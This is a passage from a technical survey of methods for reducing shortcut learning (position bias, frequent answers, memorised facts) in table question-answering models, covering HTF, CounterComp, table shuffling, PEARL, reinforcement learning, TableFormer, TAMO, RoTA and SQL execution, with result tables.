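HTF answered three or four more questions correctly than the model trained on the same data without the gradient losses. In the last version, contrastive training was only one question behind HTF. HTF came first in all three versions, but these probably share most of their questions, so the three results are not independent. HTF also failed on about 85% of the questions, which suggests that most of MultiHiertt's difficulty has other sources, such as its longer and more complex tables.

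### How much of the drop remains

Compared with ordinary training, HTF raised exact match from 62.6 to 67.9 on the validation set and from 32.2 to 39.7 on the stress test. Because both scores rose, the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 30.4 to 28.2 points. The stress-test score rose from 51% to 58% of the validation score.

Neither comparison measures exactly how much TAGOP relies on shortcuts, because the two sets contain different questions. The stress test contains only questions with a hypothetical version, while most validation questions are ordinary ones of all kinds. A better measure, which Li and colleagues do not report, would be the share of questions that a model answers correctly on both the original and the edited table.

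### Overlap between the stress test and the training data

The stress test probably reuses many questions from the training data. According to Li and colleagues' 2022 figures, TAT-HQA has only 1,324 hypothetical questions that do not require arithmetic. About 80% of the whole dataset is training data. If the same is true of these questions, about 265 are in the validation and test sets, so at least 650 or so of the stress test's 921 questions would then have to come from the training set. Li and colleagues do not discuss this or report separate scores for questions from outside the training set.

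The overlap could affect the results in two ways. First, a model trained on ordinary questions may have seen the same question dozens of times with the unedited table and the old answer. If it repeats the old answer on the edited table, it may be recalling that training example rather than using a general shortcut, such as choosing the leftmost year. The stress test would then overestimate how often the model uses general shortcuts on new tables.

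Second, a model trained on hypothetical questions has also seen the new number together with the new answer. In the net-sales example, the model could have learned to associate the assumed value of $150,000 for 2017 with the answer 2018. In the stress test, $150,000 appears in the table and the correct answer is again 2018, so some of the 5.0 points from the added data may come from remembering pairs like this.

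HTF and the model with both hypothetical questions trained on the same examples, so comparing them is fairer. But HTF's second stage repeats some of these examples for up to 60 more epochs, which could also strengthen memorised pairs. MultiHiertt is a cleaner test because its tables come from a different dataset, but it has the fewest questions.

### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues also tested five altered versions of HTF. These are the exact match scores:

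| Version | Stress test | MultiHiertt |
|---|---|---|
| Full HTF | 39.7 | 15.3 |
| Without L_f (gradient at the original question) | 39.0 | 12.5 |
| Without L_h (gradient at the changed-answer question) | 38.3 | 13.7 |
| Dot product instead of cosine | 37.7 | 12.3 |
| Gradient of the original label's score | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| Gradient at the same-answer question instead of the original | 38.2 | 13.5 |

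Removing either loss lowered the scores, with L_h making the larger difference on the stress test and L_f on MultiHiertt. The differences are small and come from single runs, so which loss mattered more on each test could be due to chance.

The version with the dot product lost most of the benefit. It scored 37.7 on the stress test, only 0.5 points above the model with both hypothetical questions and no gradient losses, and on MultiHiertt it scored 0.5 points below that model. This fits the derivation, in which a model can increase the dot product by lengthening the gradient without changing its direction.

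No version keeps HTF's second training stage but removes both losses, so some of HTF's 2.5-point advantage could come from the extra training alone. The dot-product version presumably had the same two stages and gained almost nothing, which makes this explanation less likely. It is still possible, because the dot-product losses may have cancelled the benefit of the extra training.

The version that uses the original label is harder to interpret. The score of the original answer (2018) should fall as the input moves towards the changed-answer question, but the paper does not specify whether Li and colleagues reversed the direction of the gradient to match. If they did, this version trains nearly the same behaviour as HTF, and a similar score would be expected. If they did not, it trains the opposite of what the derivation recommends and still lost only 0.5 points on the stress test, so the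 direction of the gradient would matter less than the derivation implies.

### Larger and smaller numbers

Another experiment tests whether the models can handle unusually large or small numbers. It uses the 606 threshold questions from the stress test, such as which years had net sales above $200,000. Li and colleagues multiplied relevant numbers above the threshold by 5 or 6 and divided those below it by 5 or 6. With a factor of 5, sales of $259,105 would become $1,295,525, and sales of $150,000 would become $30,000. A second set uses factors of 10 and 12. Each set has 1,212 questions because every original question is used with two factors.

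Every number stays on the same side of the threshold, so the right answers do not change. The numbers are also further from the threshold, which makes the comparison easier for anyone who understands the numbers. Yet F1 fell for all four models: HTF, contrastive training, ordinary training and training with both hypothetical questions. HTF's score fell the least with both sets of factors. Li and colleagues show the scores only in a graph, without exact values.

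They conclude that all the models still rely partly on spurious correlations. The drop could also occur because RoBERTa splits an unfamiliar number into pieces and may not represent its size well. Either way, the models do not reliably compare a number with a threshold.

The experiment is also closer to the training data of some models than others. The models trained on the same-answer questions had examples in which extreme numbers left the answer unchanged, while the model trained on ordinary questions did not. This difference cannot explain why HTF's score fell less than that of the model with both hypothetical questions, because those two models trained on the same examples.

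### Replacing and reordering the frequent years

The tests in FREB-TQA suggested that two fine-tuned models favoured "2019" because it is such a common answer in TAT-QA. Li and colleagues tested this preference more directly, on 179 "which year" questions from the TAT-QA validation set whose answers are frequent years. They changed the years in the table and text in two ways:

| Version | Left column | Middle column | Right column | Right answer if the middle column has the largest profit |
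|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 | 2018 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Years in words | two thousand and nineteen | two thousand and eighteen | two thousand and seventeen | two thousand and eighteen |
| Years in words, reordered | two thousand and seventeen | two thousand and nineteen | two thousand and eighteen | two thousand and nineteen |

The first change removes the familiar answer "2019" from the table, so a model can no longer answer by simply looking for those digits. The second change also breaks the usual order, in which the latest year comes first. A model that favours the latest year, however it is written, would now choose the middle column.

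Exact match fell for all four models when words replaced the digits, and fell further when the years were also out of order. HTF's score fell the least, though again the paper gives the results only as a graph. The first drop is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model that compares the profits correctly could still misread a column heading in an unfamiliar form. The further drop is better evidence, because the two versions in words differ only in which year is above which column. It suggests that the models had learned something about the years themselves or their usual order.

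The experiment cannot detect a model that always picks the leftmost column. The profits stay in the same place in all three versions, so such a model is right equally often in each.

### A success and a failure

Two examples show what HTF did and did not learn. In the first, the question asks in which years net sales in America exceeded $200,000. On the original table, HTF correctly chose both 2018 and 2017, with scores of 99.94 and 99.90 out of 100. After the 2017 sales were lowered to $150,000, its score for 2017 dropped to 3.81, while its score for 2018 barely changed, at 99.93. A preference for one column cannot explain why only the answer affected by the edit changed, although a memorised training example might.

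In the second, the question asks which year had the larger deferred tax asset. The original table lists 1.2 for 2019 and 0.8 for 2018, and HTF correctly answered 2019. Changing the 1.2 to 0.2 makes 2018 the right answer, but HTF still chose 2019, with a score of 99.92, and gave 2018 a score of 0.00.

Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the small size of the edit, which changes a single digit. But that change removes five sixths of the value. A shortcut would also produce the same wrong answer, because 2019 is the leftmost year and one of the most frequent answers. The model's near-certainty suggests that it hardly used the two values. Two published examples are too few to show how common either pattern is.

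### Hypothetical questions compared with edited tables

HTF relies on the idea that hypothetical questions can replace counterfactual tables in training. Li and colleagues could not afford a full comparison, but they ran a small one. They wrote 16 counterfactual tables by hand and used contrastive training to fine-tune the ordinary TAGOP model on them. They then fine-tuned the same model with HTF on the 16 corresponding pairs of hypothetical questions:

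| Training | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| With 16 pairs of hypothetical questions (HTF) | 33.9 | 41.3 |
| With 16 counterfactual tables (contrastive training) | 34.6 | 42.0 |

The model trained on edited tables answered about seven more of the 921 stress-test questions correctly. That difference is too small to establish which kind of example is better, and the two models were also trained with different objectives. Li and colleagues don't claim that either kind is more effective. They argue only that hypothetical questions are promising because they cost less, but by their own estimate a pair takes 91% as long to write as one edited table, so the time saved is small.

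Training on just 16 edited tables raised exact match by 2.4 points, while training on all of the roughly one thousand changed-answer questions raised it by 3.2. A handful of examples may be enough to teach TAGOP to rely more on the numbers, with later ones adding little. But some of the 2.4 points could come from the additional training itself. Fine-tuning the model on 16 additional ordinary questions would have separated the two explanations.

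### The limited range of the experiments

Li and colleagues tested HTF only on questions whose answers are table entries or counts, because arithmetic questions, which make up most of TAT-HQA, would have required additional modules. Extending the method to them is not straightforward, because its losses require the score of a specific answer in the table, and the answer to an arithmetic question is usually a number that appears nowhere in the input.

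All the models were versions of TAGOP, trained on financial reports. MultiHiertt is a different dataset from the same domain, so the experiments do not show whether the method would help with medical or Wikipedia tables. Those could be harder, since models are more likely to have memorized facts about well-known people and places than about a company's costs in 2018. Li and colleagues suggest trying larger models, more informative assumptions and other domains.

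No published study appears to have tried HTF on a larger or newer language model, or to have repeated the original experiments. The survey by Zhou and colleagues, which covers papers from before April 2026, does not cite the method. The *TAT-HQA* leaderboard has no entry for it either, though researchers would have little reason to submit a model that cannot do arithmetic. It is therefore unknown whether HTF would still help a model that already answers most ordinary table questions correctly.

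*COFFEQA* (2026) applies a related idea to questions answered from supplied text. It trains language models on pairs of factual and counterfactual examples, with free-form answers from a teacher model, but does not use HTF's gradient losses.

*CRAFT* applies counterfactual reasoning to tables without any training. It fills a candidate answer into the question to make a statement, writes a counterfactual version and asks a language model to gather evidence for each. If the two lines of reasoning lead to different answers, it compares their evidence before choosing. These are its accuracies on WikiTableQuestions, next to those of Table-Critic, the strongest earlier method on average:

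| Model | Table-Critic | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 14 billion parameters | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.7 | 87.8 |

The gain was smallest for GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the four models. For Qwen2.5-72B, rewriting the question as a statement already raised accuracy to 79.1, so the counterfactual version can account for only about half of the improvement. The test also uses unedited tables, on which a model can score well while relying on position or memory. The higher scores are therefore evidence of better answers on ordinary tables but do not measure whether the models rely less on shortcuts.

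## Training on contrasts that need no new annotation

HTF depends on hypothetical questions that people wrote, but a training set already contains similarly worded questions that require different calculations. A program can also reorder the tables without changing most of the answers. Reinforcement learning requires only the answers already in the dataset.

### Pairs of existing questions: CounterComp

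Some models answer a question about a table by writing a short program, such as `subtract(80, 60)`, where `subtract` is the operator. These models can learn shortcuts that link words in the question to operators. In *Using counterfactual contrast to improve compositional generalization for multi-step quantitative reasoning* (2023), Nourbakhsh, Shah and Rosé examined FinQANet, a model for financial questions. When FinQANet wrote an addition followed by a division, which usually calculates an average, the division step gave the most attention to "annual" and "per". Their method, CounterComp, shifted the attention to "average" and "per".

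CounterComp compares each training question (the anchor) with two others from the same training set:

| Role | Question | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | What was the net change in revenue from 2019 to 2020? | subtract(80, 60) |
| Positive | What is the difference in operating expenses between 2018 and 2020? | subtract(35, 30) |
| Negative | What was the rate of change of operating income from 2018 to 2019? | subtract(65, 60), then divide by 65 |

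The positive example has the same operators as the anchor, and the negative differs by one operator, here an added division. Building an index of operator sequences before training makes such examples quick to find.

CounterComp then sets aside the question words that also appear in the relevant facts from the table, such as "revenue" and "2019", because they mostly indicate which numbers to use. The remaining words, such as "the net change in", tend to indicate the operator. The anchor's remaining words are five word edits away from the positive's but only four from the negative's, so a model that relied on overall similarity in wording would group the anchor with the negative.

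To correct this, CounterComp adds a loss to the ordinary one:

L = max(‖h − h_pos‖² − ‖h − h_neg‖² + α, 0)

Here h, h_pos and h_neg are the model's internal vectors for the three questions at the step where the operators differ. Minimizing the loss moves the anchor closer to the positive and further from the negative until the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by the margin α. The margin is 1 − |d_neg − d_pos|, where each d is the number of word edits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the rescaling that Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite, five edits become about 0.53 and four become 0.44, so α is about 0.92. If the squared distances are 0.6 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative, the loss is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.92 = 0.62.

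Contrastive training on hypothetical questions works on a similar principle, but its questions share a table and differ mainly in their hypothetical assumption. CounterComp's questions also differ in their tables, years and measures, so the method has to assume that the operator changed because of the remaining words.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs. CompAQT is an earlier method that directly trains the model to attend to words that suggest an operator. PVN is another model that writes programs, and HiTab is a dataset of questions about tables with complex headings.

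| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | CompAQT | CounterComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQANet, FinQA | 68.44 | 73.74 | 74.49 |
| FinQANet, TAT-QA | 70.71 | 69.97 | 70.01 |
| FinQANet, HiTab | 30.12 | 32.23 | 32.61 |
| FinQANet, MultiHiertt | 38.94 | 40.82 | 40.85 |
| FinQANet, all four | 58.60 | 60.88 | 61.82 |
| PVN, all four | 56.64 | 59.21 | 61.20 |
| TAGOP, TAT-QA | 43.25 | 43.88 | 45.38 |

CounterComp beat ordinary training in every case except FinQANet on TAT-QA, where accuracy fell from 73.33 to 70.56 on one-step programs but rose from 64.88 to 66.90 on programs with three or more steps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that TAT-QA uses few combinations of operations, so memorised patterns often work. Discouraging these patterns can therefore lower a model's score on test questions where the patterns give the right answer.

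With FinQANet, CounterComp leads CompAQT by less than one point on every dataset. The choice of loss margin matters more than the choice between these methods. On the combined data, a fixed margin of 1 scored 59.58, and its gain over ordinary training was less than a third of CounterComp's.

The strongest evidence that CounterComp reduces memorisation comes from FinQA questions whose combination of operators never appeared in training. Accuracy on these rose from 65.74% to 73.53%. When FinQANet was trained on FinQA and tested on the other three datasets, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.6 points.

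These experiments mostly gave the model the relevant facts directly, so they do not test whether it finds the right cell in a full table. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried changing an operand in both the facts and the program. This gave 70.80 on TAT-QA, about the same as ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on HiTab and MultiHiertt. They used this variant in place of Li and colleagues' Learning to Imagine, whose published results they could not reproduce, possibly because their version of TAT-HQA differed from the original.

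### Shuffled copies of a table

Reordering a table creates a contrast in which the answer's position changes but the answer doesn't. Suppose the answer is in the leftmost of two year columns for 70 of 100 training questions. Adding a copy of each table with the two columns swapped puts the answer on the left in 100 of 200 examples, so position no longer predicts it. Random shuffling has a similar effect. With four shuffled copies of each table plus the original, the answer is on the left in about 54% of examples on average.

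Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *TableFormer*, trained TaPas in this way on SQA, with a program updating the location of each answer. The scores are medians of five runs:

| Shuffled copies per table | Accuracy: original order | Accuracy: shuffled | Variation percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 8.1 |
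| 8 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 7.0 |

With a single shuffled copy of each table, reordering no longer lowered accuracy, but it still changed about 10% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in roughly equal numbers. TaPas no longer favoured the original order, but its answers still depended on order. Yang and colleagues suggest that 16 copies lowered accuracy because so many versions of a table confuse the model about the table's row and column numbers.

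Shuffling cannot weaken a preference for frequent answers. If 2019 is the answer to 30% of the training questions, it is also the answer to 30% of the shuffled copies. Remembered facts also stay correct in every copy, so a model can still answer from memory.

Other training sets combine reordering with other changes. *Table-GPT*, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on many table tasks, did worse on average when its training left out column permutations (*Table-GPT*, 2023). Zhao and colleagues combined shuffled tables with new headings and rephrased questions from a language model, which could weaken the link between "how many" and counting. *TableGPT2* (2024) describes replacing column names and category values with anonymous ones to prepare the model for messy data. This could also discourage answers from memory, because a model cannot match an anonymous name to a fact it knows.

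### Transposed tables

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the FREB-TQA systems on transposed tables. After this training, TAPEX's loss in exact match fell from 55.36 to 43.11 points, OmniTab's from 57.84 to 41.71 and TaPas's from 60.98 to 46.83. Between 72% and 78% of each loss remained, and all three systems still lost far more than GPT-3.5, which had not received this training.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned systems may need a different architecture or more varied tables in pretraining. They do not report whether training on transposed tables lowered accuracy on ordinary ones.

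### Training on the hardest order: PEARL

Random shuffling rarely produces the few orders that cause the most errors, so *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on difficult orders instead. It reorders the worked examples in a prompt, whose order should not affect the answer.

Three examples have six possible orders. Suppose one model has an error of 0.2 on five orders and 2.0 on the sixth, while another has an error of 0.6 on all six. Training that minimises the average error selects the first model (0.5 against 0.6). PEARL minimises the largest error, so it selects the second (0.6 against 2.0).

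PEARL trains two networks in turn:

1. A smaller network reads the examples and estimates how much swapping each pair would increase the language model's error.
2. It converts these estimates into a probability distribution over orders and samples an order from it.
3. The smaller network adjusts its weights to find orders that increase the error.
4. The language model adjusts its weights to reduce its error on those orders.

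After training, the developer discards the smaller network, so PEARL adds no cost when the model answers questions.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 13 language tasks and tested it on four others. They tried every order of the examples and measured word overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary training: average | Worst order | Random shuffling: average | Worst order | PEARL: average | Worst order |
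|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four examples, random shuffling raised the worst-order score by 1.2 points and PEARL raised it by 9.0. But PEARL's worst-order score was 23.5 points below its average, so the model remained highly sensitive to order.

Chen and colleagues did not test PEARL on tables, but they suggest extending it to other inputs whose order should not matter, such as sets of documents or images. *The Power of Order* only proposes training on the most harmful table orders, which would be slow. Searching for those orders takes about 10 seconds per example on one A100 graphics card, or about 28 hours for 10,000 questions, and would have to be repeated as the model changed. PEARL's smaller network avoids a separate search for each example,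 but for tables it would have to order both the rows and the columns.

Tables also pose a problem that worked examples do not, because moving a row can change its meaning. In a financial table with two rows named "Products", the hardest order may be the one that moves a row into the wrong section. Training on that order would then mean training on a table that no longer supports the reference answer.

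### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce reference answers or worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good solutions it writes itself. *Reasoning-Table* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5-7B. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and another 0.2 if it followed the required format. Training then made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

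Unlike many papers on training methods, *Reasoning-Table* includes a test on reordered tables. These are the exact match scores on WikiTableQuestions:

| Training | Original | Columns shuffled | Rows shuffled | Both shuffled | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table training | 57.27 | 56.80 | 51.56 | 47.26 | 10.01 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 57.21 | 53.61 | 48.82 | 46.38 | 10.83 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.35 | 68.46 | 64.70 | 57.66 | 14.69 |
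| Reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 70.31 | 68.58 | 66.80 | 5.95 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 75.46 | 74.50 | 70.80 | 68.20 | 7.26 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked solutions gave almost the same score on the original tables, but shuffling them reduced the score by less than half as much with reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the model finding its own solutions instead of imitating those of another model.

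Some of the remaining loss may come from questions whose answers depend on row order, rather than from a failure of the models. Lei and colleagues do not mention removing such questions, and Zhou and colleagues used a word list to flag about 10% of WikiTableQuestions as possibly order-dependent. These questions could also explain why shuffling rows hurt all five models more than shuffling columns did.

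The other robustness test in *Reasoning-Table* changes the text format. Neither test changes cell values, so the results do not show whether reinforcement learning reduces reliance on frequent answers or remembered facts.

### Why a reward for the final answer can reinforce a shortcut

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to "In which year was the net profit larger?", where the right answer is 2018. Leaving out the format reward, the solutions might receive these rewards:

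| How the solution reaches its answer | Solutions | Answer | Reward | Difference from the average (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the two profits | 8 | 2018 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Guesses 2018 because it is a frequent answer | 4 | 2018 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Takes the leftmost year | 4 | 2019 | 0 | −0.75 |

Training reinforces the guess as strongly as the comparison. It discourages the guess only on questions where 2018 is wrong, so a shortcut that always works on the training set is never penalized. Relying on remembered facts is rarely penalized, because most training tables agree with them. If all 16 solutions are correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if every solution relied on memory.

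Lei and colleagues got their best results after removing the questions that a larger model always answered correctly. This may have removed some questions that a model can answer using shortcuts, though they did not test for that.

*Table-R1* (2025) also describes rewards for accuracy and format, and *STaR* (2025) mainly rewards exact matches with the reference answer. *TabXLLM* (2025), a paper on predicting labels from table data, proves that a model whose predictions ignore column order earns the same expected reward under any order. A model can also earn the same expected reward under any order when its predictions do depend on column order, because the effects of changed answers can cancel out, as they did for TaPas.

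Rewarding a model for citing the right cells, as well as for answering correctly, can help distinguish answers reached by comparing values from guesses. In a variant of their method, Lei and colleagues multiplied the answer reward by 1 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the number of correctly cited cells divided by the number of distinct cells in the model's citations and the reference list combined. If the reference list contains the two profits, a correct solution that cites only those two cells gets a reward of 1.2, and one that cites neither gets 1. A language model supplied the reference list where a dataset did not already mark the relevant cells, so this needed no new human labels.

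The added reward raised exact match from 80.35 to 80.95 on WikiTableQuestions and lowered it from 79.62 to 79.47 on TAT-QA. Lei and colleagues did not report scores on reordered tables for this variant.

Newer work on images of tables also rewards more than the final answer. *V-tableR1* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome worsens shortcut learning in visual tasks, and adds feedback on the reasoning process. *MERIT* (2026) gives separate rewards for the cited cells, the calculation, the final answer and the format. An unsupported guess receives less reward under these methods, but a model could still choose its answer by a shortcut and then cite the right cells. Changing the values in those cells would show whether the answer depends on them.

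## Table encoders and executed code

Training on shuffled tables makes a model less sensitive to row and column order, but some sensitivity remains because the model still receives each table in a particular order. A table encoder can leave that order out of the input, and a database query can compute an answer that does not depend on that order. Neither approach requires new questions or edited tables.

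### TableFormer: attention without row and column numbers

TaPas gives every token a row number, a column number and a position in the whole sequence, so it can learn where answers usually appear. Yang and colleagues give an example with a table that includes the songs "Screwed Up" (5:02) and "Ghetto Queen" (5:00). When asked for the longest song length, TaPas answers 5:00, but after the first row moves to the end of the table, it answers 5:02. Both answers come from the last row, which they attribute to a bias in the training data.

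TableFormer, their 2022 model, removes the row and column numbers and restarts the position count in every cell. The model still knows the order of the words within a cell, but not where the cell is. To show which cells belong together, TableFormer adds a term to the attention score between each pair of tokens:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *b*(relation between *i* and *j*)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are vectors of length *d* that the model computes from the two tokens, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The bias *b* is a learned number that depends on which of 13 relations holds between the tokens, such as "same row", "same column" or "cell to its column heading". One relation covers all pairs that fit none of the others. Each attention head (one of several sets of attention weights in a layer) learns its own 13 numbers.

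Suppose the cell "5:02" attends to the two song titles, and the first term is 1 for both. If the bias is 1 for "Screwed Up", which is in the same row, and 0 for "Ghetto Queen", the scores are 2 and 1, and softmax gives the titles weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Reordering the rows doesn't change the first term or which cells share a row, so the weights stay the same.

These are the accuracies on SQA before and after Yang and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns:

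| Model | Original | Shuffled | Variation percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas, base size | 61.1 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| TableFormer, base size | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.2 |
| TaPas, large | 66.8 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| TableFormer, large | 70.3 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| TaPas, large, with extra pretraining | 70.6 | 66.1 | 10.8 |
| TableFormer, large, with extra pretraining | 72.4 | 72.3 | 0.1 |

The few remaining changes come from tables with identical columns, where the dataset labels only one of them as correct. Training TaPas on shuffled tables left far more changes.

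TableFormer's biases almost completely replace the row and column numbers. Without the row numbers, column numbers and overall positions, TaPas fell from 57.6 to 29.1 on the SQA development questions, while TableFormer fell only from 62.2 to 61.9. The "same row" relation matters most. Without it, TableFormer's accuracy fell from 62.1 to 32.1.

TableFormer also did better on unshuffled tables, but its advantage was smaller for stronger models. On WikiTableQuestions, it raised accuracy from 24.1 to 34.8 for the base model and from 50.4 to 52.6 for the large model with extra pretraining.

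A model that cannot detect row order cannot answer questions about it, such as which entry is at the top. Yang and colleagues found 4 such questions among the 125 in SQA that TaPas answered correctly and TableFormer did not. They did not check the rest of the roughly 1,800 questions, so the true number could be higher. Such a model could make more errors on financial tables with repeated row labels, like the two "Products" rows in the earlier example.

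Like training on shuffled tables, TableFormer does nothing about shortcuts that don't involve position.

### TAMO and RoTA: adding a graph to a language model

TableFormer is a small model that selects cells. Large language models learn from ordered text, so developers cannot simply remove the positions from them. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, instead add a second representation of the table. Their system, TAMO, works in four steps:

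1. It turns the table into a hypergraph, a graph whose connections can join any number of points. Each cell is a point, and each row and each column is a connection that joins all its cells.
2. An encoder passes information from the cells to their rows and columns and back again. It treats the cells in a row or column as an unordered set.
3. It averages all the resulting vectors into one and converts this into a token that the language model can read.
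4. The language model receives this token, followed by the table as ordinary text and the question.

Developers can leave the language model unchanged and train only the encoder and the conversion step.

Li and colleagues tested TAMO on StructQA, a benchmark they built with 7,500 questions about 500 tables from WikiTableQuestions. The questions concern the layout, such as which value is in a given row and column or which distinct values a column contains. These are the accuracies with Llama 2, before and after shuffling:

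| Training of the language model | Graph only | Text only | Graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 → 7.1 | 37.8 → 29.9 | 59.1 → 43.5 |
| Small added set of weights | 7.9 → 7.0 | 45.9 → 35.9 | 67.7 → 42.8 |
| All weights | 6.9 → 6.3 | 62.0 → 42.9 | 69.4 → 43.7 |

The graph helped, but much of its benefit disappeared when the order changed. For the fully trained model, it added 7.4 points on the original tables and only 0.8 on the shuffled ones. These results come from single runs, so the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

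*RoTA* (November 2026) suggests that averaging everything into one token loses useful information. The RoTA system averages the cells, rows and columns separately and gives the language model three tokens. On StructQA, RoTA scored 65.37, compared with 59.87 for a new implementation of TAMO. Repeating TAMO's token three times gave 61.07, and using three tokens from randomly mixed groups gave 58.33. The gain therefore comes mainly from keeping the cells, rows and columns separate.

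RoTA was also more accurate on reordered tables:

| System | Original | Rows shuffled | Columns shuffled | Both shuffled | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMO | 59.87 | 54.80 | 56.20 | 53.27 | 6.60 |
| RoTA | 65.37 | 60.13 | 60.27 | 57.27 | 8.10 |

RoTA lost more points than TAMO, so its lead narrowed from 5.5 to 4.0 points. It also lost a slightly larger share of its original score (12% against 11%). The difference between the two losses is only about 22 of the 1,500 test questions, and these results also come from single runs. By another measure, RoTA was more stable, since it gave the same answer before and after both changes for 55.0% of the questions, compared with 50.6% for TAMO.

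Order still matters because the language model has to take the actual values from the text. An average keeps little detail; for example, 4 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 7. If a question asks for the revenue in 2018, the added tokens may help the model recognise the table's structure, but the figure 37,566 appears in full only in the text, where the model still has to match it to "Total revenue" and "2018" by the order of the entries. Reordering the table changes this text, so the answer can change even when the added tokens do not. TAMO scores only about 7 without the text, which shows how little the model can answer from the graph alone.

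The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because TAMO lost 15.6 points in Li and colleagues' test but only 6.6 in the RoTA comparison. One difference is that the RoTA test kept the first column in place to preserve the row identifiers. Four of the five question types in StructQA include a row number or require one as the answer, so their answers stay correct after shuffling only if each row keeps its number as a label. Moving these labels away from the start of the row could make the questions harder.

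The RoTA test also reordered only the text and kept the original graph. RoTA's program identifies rows in the graph by their position, so these identifiers could change if a table arrived in a different order. The test did not measure how RoTA would perform in that case.

With a newer language model, Qwen3-8B, RoTA scored 80.07 and TAMO scored 66.73 on the original StructQA tables. *RoTA* gives no results on shuffled tables for this model. The tests of both systems left the table values unchanged, so they do not show whether a graph reduces reliance on frequent answers or remembered facts.

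### Why a correct query ignores row order

Suppose a database stores the financial table from the opening section under the name `results`, with one row per year:

| year | revenue | costs | profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34,298 | 4,550 | 29,748 |
| 2018 | 37,566 | 6,240 | 31,326 |

This SQL query finds the year with the larger profit:

`SELECT year FROM results ORDER BY profit DESC LIMIT 1`

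The database sorts the rows by profit, highest first, and returns the year from the first row. The result is 2018 regardless of the order of the rows in the stored table. The order of the columns does not matter either, because the query refers to them by name. However, if two years tie for the highest profit, the database may return either one.

This guarantee applies only to the execution. A language model still has to read the headings, choose a column and write the query, and a shortcut can affect each of these steps. The next table compares the correct query with three faulty ones:

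| Query | Original (right answer 2018) | Rows swapped (2018) | 2019 revenue raised to 38,298 (2019) | 2018 costs raised to 16,240 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by profit, as above | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Sort by revenue | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 2018 |
| `SELECT year FROM results LIMIT 1` | 2019 | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 |
| `SELECT 2018` | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |

The edited tables in the last two columns include the updated profits. Sorting by revenue uses the wrong column but fails only when the costs change. The third query takes whichever row the database returns first, usually the first one stored if the table is small. The last query contains the answer, so the database runs code that never uses the table.

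A model can write a remembered fact into a query as a condition. Suppose a football database lists a French player as Italian. Asked for the capital of the player's country, a model might use `WHERE country = 'France'` instead of taking the country from the player's row. The database would run the query correctly, but the query would be wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues' SQL method, which hid the values from the model, lost little accuracy on changed facts. But a model that cannot see the values may not know how they are written in the table, for example as "USA" or "United States".

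Column order can affect the writing of the query as well, as Binder's results in FREB-TQA suggest.

### Moving faulty rows: direct reading and a code agent

In their October 2026 study of imperfect tables, Zhang and colleagues tested whether access to code makes a model less sensitive to position. The tables contained errors such as missing or impossible values and inconsistent formats. The models had to find every critical row, meaning one with an error that could affect the answer to a question.

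Zhang and colleagues used 60 pairs of questions and tables. They grouped the critical rows of each table into a block and moved the block through five positions from top to bottom, using three orders for the remaining rows. In direct mode, the model read the table and listed the faulty rows in a single response. As a code agent, it read the same table but could also inspect it with Python, using up to five responses.

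The table shows how often each model found all the critical rows, in percent. The last column gives the difference between bottom and top in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Model and mode | Top | Second | Middle | Fourth | Bottom | Bottom minus top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, direct | 61.1 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 11.7 (4.0 to 20.2) |
| Qwen Plus, code | 66.1 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 7.2 (−0.6 to 15.8) |
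| MiniMax-M2.5, direct | 47.8 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 11.7 (4.6 to 19.1) |
| MiniMax-M2.5, code | 38.3 | 38.3 | 48.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 5.0 (−2.6 to 13.6) |
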